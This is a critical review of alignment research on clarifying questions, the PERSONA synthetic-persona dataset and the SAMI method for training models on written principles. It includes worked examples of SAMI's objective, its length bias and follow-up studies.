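A question is also useless if the user can't answer it. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied software bug reports with missing details. Someone reporting a bug can usually share an error message but is unlikely to know the order in which internal components run. The researchers rewarded questions that were relevant, answerable, varied and not already answered in the report. They did not directly reward fixing the bug, because running a coding agent for every set of questions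 would have cost too much.

The agent fixed 22.4% of 250 bugs when it worked from incomplete reports without asking questions, and 41.6% when it had the full reports. With questions from the trained model, an average of 3.0 per report, it fixed 36.8%. With GPT-5's questions, an average of 5.1, it fixed 35.6%. That is a difference of only three bugs, so the real gain is that users have fewer questions to answer. Without the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, hardly better than asking nothing. Even with the full method, only about 37% of the questions counted as answerable from the complete report.

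These methods have not yet made asking common. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes clarifying behaviour as still scarce in practice.

### PERSONA and pluralistic alignment

STaR-GATE used ten personas in its test set. In *PERSONA* (2025), Castricato, Lile and colleagues, including Fränken, built a much larger set of personas for work on pluralistic alignment, which aims to serve people with differing values instead of one average user.

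Castricato and colleagues argue that ordinary preference training reinforces majority views because it treats the people who supply labels as one "representative" user. If 60% of raters prefer one answer to a political question and 40% prefer another, training on the pooled labels will tend to favour the majority's answer, and the model may then give it to everyone. They also cite a theoretical result that a single model can't satisfy groups whose preferences conflict. PERSONA provides data for testing possible remedies, including models that learn about users by asking, but it doesn't test the claims themselves.

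#### How they built the personas and the feedback

The researchers began with individual records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. These records show how attributes combine in one person, while published census tables mostly give totals for each attribute. The researchers added personality traits using published statistics, and values and quirks from a list they had compiled. GPT-4 removed about 8.5% of the profiles as inconsistent and filled in details such as lifestyle. This produced 1,586 personas.

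The questions came from PRISM, a collection of conversations that people around the world had with language models. The researchers removed unsuitable prompts and those GPT-4 did not classify as controversial, leaving 3,868 of 8,011. They paired questions with personas at random because a model might otherwise have learned to guess a user's opinions from the topic.

For each pair, GPT-4 first answered without seeing the persona, then rewrote the answer to suit it. The researchers assumed that the persona would prefer the rewrite, and a model playing the persona agreed 96% of the time. The dataset has 200 such pairs for each persona, or 317,200 in total. This procedure barely accounts for users who would prefer the original answer. It is also somewhat circular, since GPT-4 both wrote and evaluated the answers.

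#### Validation and test results

To check the role-playing, the researchers had 80 people imitate 20 of the personas and compared their choices with those of models imitating the same personas. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4's values were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, which is substantial agreement. Because the participants were also acting, the result shows that people and GPT-4 portray a given character similarly, which could happen if both relied on the same stereotype. It does not show that real people with that background would make the same choices.

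In another test, the researchers removed one attribute at a time from the personas and found that no single attribute dominated the choices.

In the PERSONA benchmark, a model answers a question and a judge decides whether the answer needs revising to suit a particular persona. Models given no information about the persona passed about 5% of the time. A sensible answer for a general reader can fail for lack of personal detail, so this low pass rate is not evidence of bias towards the majority. Models did best when they were given the persona and summarised the parts relevant to the question before answering. None of the published tests let a model learn about the persona by asking questions, so they don't show how a model trained with STaR-GATE would do.

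#### Are synthetic personas representative?

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 63 studies that used synthetic personas, including PERSONA, in *Whose Personae?*. They found that 65% did not explicitly discuss whether their personas were representative, and 60% tested models in settings unlike normal use. For example, few users describe themselves to a chatbot with a list of traits such as "Openness: Extremely High", which the reviewers quote from PERSONA.

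The first criticism applies more strongly to STaR-GATE. It prompted GPT-4 to write personas who could be characters in a story with a complex plot, and the results include a semi-retired criminal profiler who writes crime novels. PERSONA does much of what the reviewers recommend, since it names a target population and draws on census data, but the reviewers also warn that accurate demographics do not make an experiment realistic.

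Castricato and colleagues concede much of this in their paper. They say that the personas cover only the United States, that simulated feedback may differ from real preferences, and that models may portray marginalised groups less well or repeat stereotypes about them. They defend the approach mainly as practical, because researchers can test different methods on exactly the same simulated users, which is hard to do with real people, and can follow up with field tests.

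That defence works best where simulated users behave like real ones. In the GATE study, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 could stand in for people on the subject of articles or email addresses, but not on the ethics of stealing bread. PERSONA's questions were chosen to be controversial, so they are probably more like the ethical question.

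## SAMI: training a model to follow written principles without preference labels

Whereas Social Contract AI and STaR-GATE have a model find out what people want, SAMI trains a base model to follow principles that are already written down. In *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) hypothesised that a base model already weakly links principles to the behaviour that fits them. Its training text presumably includes many requests for a short summary that are followed by one. If the hypothesis is right, further training only has to strengthen the link.

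Fränken and his coauthors cite two earlier studies that steered base models with few examples. In one, 1,000 examples were enough. In the other, a prompt containing principles and a few sample answers made a base model perform about as well as an instruction-tuned one. Both methods still needed carefully chosen examples. SAMI doesn't need these examples, or the preference labels and separate reward model that Constitutional AI uses.

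### How the algorithm works

1. An instruction-tuned model, the principle writer, receives the names of two principles, such as "concise" and "comprehensive". It writes a definition and an opposite for each.
2. Combining these gives four constitutions, from "be concise and comprehensive" to "be lengthy and incomplete".
3. For each query, the researchers draw two constitutions at random, and the target model writes one answer under each.
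4. A copy of the original base model computes the log probability of both answers under both constitutions, which makes a table of four numbers.
5. Training adjusts this copy to raise the two entries where an answer meets its own constitution, relative to the two where it meets the other one.

The trained copy then writes the answers for the next round, and the researchers train a fresh copy of the base model on them. This is a simplified form of expert iteration. The first two experiments used three rounds, with 256, 512 and 768 queries, and only twelve updates to the model's weights.

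SAMI's training does not label any answer as good. The model learns to follow a constitution such as "Be lengthy and incomplete" just as it learns to follow any other. It shows the desired behaviour only when someone gives it the desired constitution after training.

### The objective

SAMI tries to increase the conditional mutual information between answers and constitutions:

I(Y;C|X) = E[log (p(y|x,c) / p(y|x))].

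X is the query, C the constitution and Y the answer, and x, c and y are their particular values. The numerator is the probability of the answer under its own constitution, and the denominator is its marginal probability, the average over all constitutions. E is the average over queries, constitutions and answers. If the model ignores its constitution, the two probabilities are equal and the mutual information is zero.

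Fränken and colleagues could not compute this quantity directly, so they maximised an estimate built from two lower bounds of a type called InfoNCE. It comes from contrastive learning, where a model learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. OpenAI's CLIP learned in the same two-sided way to match images with captions. For one query x and n sampled constitutions, the objective is the expected value of

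(1/2n) Σⱼ [ log( π(yⱼ|x,cⱼ) / (1/n) Σₖ π(yₖ|x,cⱼ) ) + log( π(yⱼ|x,cⱼ) / (1/n) Σₖ π(yⱼ|x,cₖ) ) ].

Here π is the probability under the model, cⱼ is the j-th constitution, yⱼ is the answer written under it, and k runs over all n constitution-answer pairs. The first term compares answers under a fixed constitution (the contrast over responses), and the second compares constitutions for a fixed answer (the contrast over constitutions). Neither term can exceed log n, because the denominator always includes the probability in the numerator.

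A constructed example with two constitutions shows how differently the two terms behave. The entries are log probabilities.

| | Under constitution 1 | Under constitution 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1, written under constitution 1 | −20 | −22 |
| Answer 2, written under constitution 2 | −31 | −30 |

Each answer is more probable under its own constitution, as it should be. The contrast over constitutions compares the numbers within each row, giving 0.57 for answer 1 and 0.38 for answer 2. The average is about 0.47 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), and the maximum possible is log 2, about 0.69.

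The contrast over responses compares the log probabilities within each column. Under constitution 1, the matching answer has −20 and the other has −31, so the term is at its maximum of 0.69. Under constitution 2, the matching answer has −30 and the other has −22, so the term is −7.31. This second term is low only because answer 2 is less probable overall. Answer 2 might just be longer, since every additional token lowers the log probability.

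The problem arises because Fränken and colleagues leave out a division in the derivation. Strictly, each probability in the contrast over responses should be divided by the answer's marginal probability, but they assume that the marginal is the same for all the sampled answers. In the example, the marginals differ by a factor of about 18,000. With the division restored, the contrast comes to 0.48, almost the same as the other contrast. Without it, nearly all the training signal from the contrast over responses goes into making answer 2 more probable and answer 1 less probable under constitution 2. If answer 2 is longer, this favours long answers.

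Adjusting the scores for length would reduce the effect. If the two answers had 20 and 30 tokens, each would average −1 per token under its own constitution. The loss code printed in the paper uses the log probabilities it receives without adjusting them for length. An appendix mentions a normalisation involving average sequence length, so the scores may have been adjusted before reaching this code, but the description is too brief to be sure.

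The reported values of the bound are also hard to interpret. Before any training, Fränken and colleagues measured 1.27 on queries that test helpfulness and 1.91 on queries that test harmlessness. These measurements refer to a set of four constitutions, which caps the bound at 1.39 nats, or 2 bits. Training used two constitutions per query, which would cap it at 0.69 nats. So 1.91 is possible only if the unit is bits, which the paper doesn't state, or if the calculation differed from the printed formula. If the unit is bits, the base model was already near the ceiling on harmlessness, which doesn't fit the hypothesis that the link between constitutions and responses is weak before training. The starting values for summaries, 0.10 and 0.19, fit that hypothesis better.

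### Dialogue

The first experiment trained Mistral-7B, a small open base model, on requests from a public dialogue dataset made by Anthropic. Claude 3 Opus wrote the two principles, "helpful" and "harmless". GPT-4 then received a constitution containing both and chose which of two answers followed it better, for 250 requests testing helpfulness and 250 testing harmlessness.

After three rounds, the trained model beat the base model in 66% of comparisons on helpful queries and 77% on harmless ones. Against Mistral-7B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the same base model, it won about 54% and 57%. These figures are corrected for length, because the trained model's answers had grown longer and GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. The researchers calculated separate win rates for comparisons where the trained model's answer was longer and where it wasn't, then averaged the two.

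When asked how to pick a lock, the base model gave instructions, while the trained model suggested a locksmith and said, questionably, that picking locks is illegal in most places. But under the harmlessness principle, responses should also offer detailed alternatives, and the researchers had removed training answers that began with "I'm sorry". Part of the 77% may therefore come from fewer flat refusals. For example, when a user asked for pranks to play with a pen, the base model refused, while the trained model offered five harmless ideas, two of which were the same.

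Some of the trained answers also repeat the constitution's wording. The constitution asks for responses that are "detailed and insightful", and the trained model introduced "a detailed and insightful recipe" for pumpkin pie. It also told users that a request was outside "the scope of my constitution". Such phrases make it easier to identify the constitution from the answer, which is what mutual information measures, but they don't improve the answer. They could also sway a judge that has just read the same words.

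### Summaries, and weak models writing for strong ones

In the second experiment, models had to write concise and comprehensive summaries of Reddit posts. The experiment compared principles written by Claude 3 Opus with principles written by the much weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct, and used them to train Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B. This tested whether a weak model could write the principles for a stronger one, which would matter if developers one day had no model stronger than the one they were training.

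| Target model and principle writer | Win rate against its own base model | Win rate against Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, weak writer | 70.8% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B, strong writer | 70.0% | 44.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, weak writer | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, strong writer | 61.6% | 68.8% |

The weak writer did about as well as the strong one, which shows that a weak model can phrase a simple principle well enough to train a stronger one. The writer's task was easy, though, because it only had to define two principles and their opposites, for instance "Summaries should be brief and to the point, avoiding unnecessary details." Deciding which principles a stronger model should have is a harder problem, and the researchers had already done that themselves.

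### Principles the model had not seen

For the third experiment, Fränken and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3-70B on more varied principles. Claude wrote twenty principles and their opposites, including ones that called for summaries in pirate jargon, in emojis or in the style of Shakespeare. The researchers used fifteen for training and kept five for testing.

The trained model won 60% of comparisons against the base model on the fifteen principles and 63% on the five new ones. When it first reasoned about how to apply the principles, its win rates rose to about 68% and 67%. In one example, the models were asked to summarize a post about a breakup empathetically and in pirate jargon. The base model gave the writer a pep talk instead of a summary, while the trained model retold the post in pirate jargon.

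The similar results on old and new principles suggest that the model became better at following summarising instructions in general. However, the held-out principles (satirical, philosophical, motivational, analytical and sarcastic) resembled those in the training set, which included humorous and sceptical. All of them concern the style or content of a summary, so the result provides little evidence about a principle such as "protect the user's privacy".

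### Does SAMI beat instruction tuning?

Fränken and colleagues conclude from the dialogue experiment that SAMI "aligns models better than instruction tuning". Their significance tests, which use a different length correction, only partly support this. On harmless queries the win rate was 57.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 51.7% to 63.9%. On helpful queries it was 54.1%, with an interval of 47.9% to 60.3%, which includes a tie (50%). On summaries, the trained Mistral-7B won fewer than half of its comparisons with its instruction-tuned counterpart, but the difference could be due to chance.

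Mixtral's higher scores are weak evidence for SAMI, because its opponent was the instruction-tuned version of a smaller model. With the strong writer's principles, Mixtral won 58% of those comparisons before SAMI training, which added about eleven percentage points. The paper didn't compare Mixtral or Llama-3-70B with its own instruction-tuned version.

The test also favored SAMI, because GPT-4 judged how well answers followed the constitution used in training, and Mistral-7B-Instruct had never trained on it. SAMI seems to have brought a small base model roughly level with its instruction-tuned version on a few chosen principles. That is still a considerable change, since Mistral-7B won only about 23% of the dialogue comparisons and 25% of the summary comparisons before training. It closed most of the gap in twelve updates without seeing any examples of good answers, which is good evidence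 that the base model already had much of the ability to follow these principles.

### Practical limits and misuse

Training for too long makes the model produce gibberish. The objective only requires that answers written under different constitutions be distinguishable, and strange text can satisfy that. Fränken and colleagues prevented this by keeping the number of updates small. The usual remedy, a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour, did not help in their early tests. In the summary experiments, they countered the tendency towards longer answers by making concision a principle, but this does not help when a task needs detail.

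SAMI also depends on a suitable principle writer. Opposing principles have to differ enough for the contrasts to work, and the base model has to respond at least slightly to the principles from the start. People chose the principles, shortened Claude's dialogue definitions and filtered the answers, although the abstract describes the method as needing no human oversight. The principle writers had also been instruction-tuned, so human examples and judgments still had an indirect influence.

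Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that the method could also teach a model to follow harmful principles. It already did so in the dialogue experiment, where one of the opposites told the model to "Disregard ethical and legal integrity". They withheld the dialogue responses from their public code for this reason. They argue that following principles is more likely to help developers steer models through system messages (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and so make the models harder to misuse. That is reasonable when the developer writes the principles and users can't replace them, but anyone can write the constitution for an openly available model. The reported win rates cover only the helpful and harmless constitution, so they don't show how readily the trained model follows the harmful one.

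### Work that builds on SAMI

Govande (2025), in *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings*, applied SAMI to a wider range of tasks, including coding, mathematics and roleplay. The first attempt failed because the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote answers that differed too little between constitutions to learn from, so its instruction-tuned version had to write them instead. The base model's link between principles and behaviour was too weak for SAMI to strengthen, so SAMI trained it to copy a better model.

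With those answers, SAMI won 58% of comparisons against supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers. It won 57.5% against direct preference optimization, the method that TO-GATE used to contrast good and bad questions. GPT-4 judged how well each answer followed the given principles. When GPT-4 was given no principles, all three methods scored within a point of 50%. Govande had expected this, since the training pushes a model towards both a principle and its opposite and should make little difference when nobody specifies either. The result also means that SAMI's gains were in following instructions rather than in the general quality of the answers.

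"Think step by step" was one of the training principles, and mathematics was among the categories where SAMI most improved adherence. Yet in a separate test on grade-school problems, SAMI raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for supervised fine-tuning. With ten attempts per problem, the gains were 3.9 and 10.1 points. Govande suggests that some of SAMI's training was wasted on the other principle in the constitution, writing in the typesetting language LaTeX. A simpler explanation is that SAMI's objective doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct. But the fine-tuning data had not been checked for correctness either, so imitating worked solutions seems to teach more mathematics than learning to tell them from short ones.

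*ENIGMA* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2025) combines a SAMI-style contrast between principles and answers, a penalty for large shifts in the model's internal states, and reinforcement learning that rewards the format of the model's reasoning. The researchers work at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation and took their principles from its editorial policies.

Scoring every answer under every principle made each training step about ten times slower than reinforcement learning alone. A faster version, which makes its comparisons within each training batch, took 1.0 to 1.2 times as long as reinforcement learning did. The slower version is close to what SAMI does, and the number of scores it needs grows with the square of the number of constitutions. This adds little computation with two constitutions per query but would add a lot with fifty.

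They also found that simple negations of the editorial principles shared most of their wording with the originals, and the model's responses to the two were hard to tell apart. After they rewrote the opposites to describe different procedures, the measured contrast rose from about 2.4 to 6.4 for a one-billion-parameter model. SAMI's opposites are often simple negations too, so rewriting them in the same way might give it a stronger signal. Seneque and colleagues caution that bounds of this kind can be loose and biased in small samples, and they don't treat their training loss as a calibrated measure of mutual information.

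The full method raised that model's score by 12.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and by 6.9 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The GPQA gain was a relative improvement of 51%, which implies a rise from about 14% to 21%, still below the 25% that guessing among the four options would give. Some of that gain may come from the model learning to put its answers in the required format. The gains on both tests can't be credited to SAMI alone because the method has several parts.
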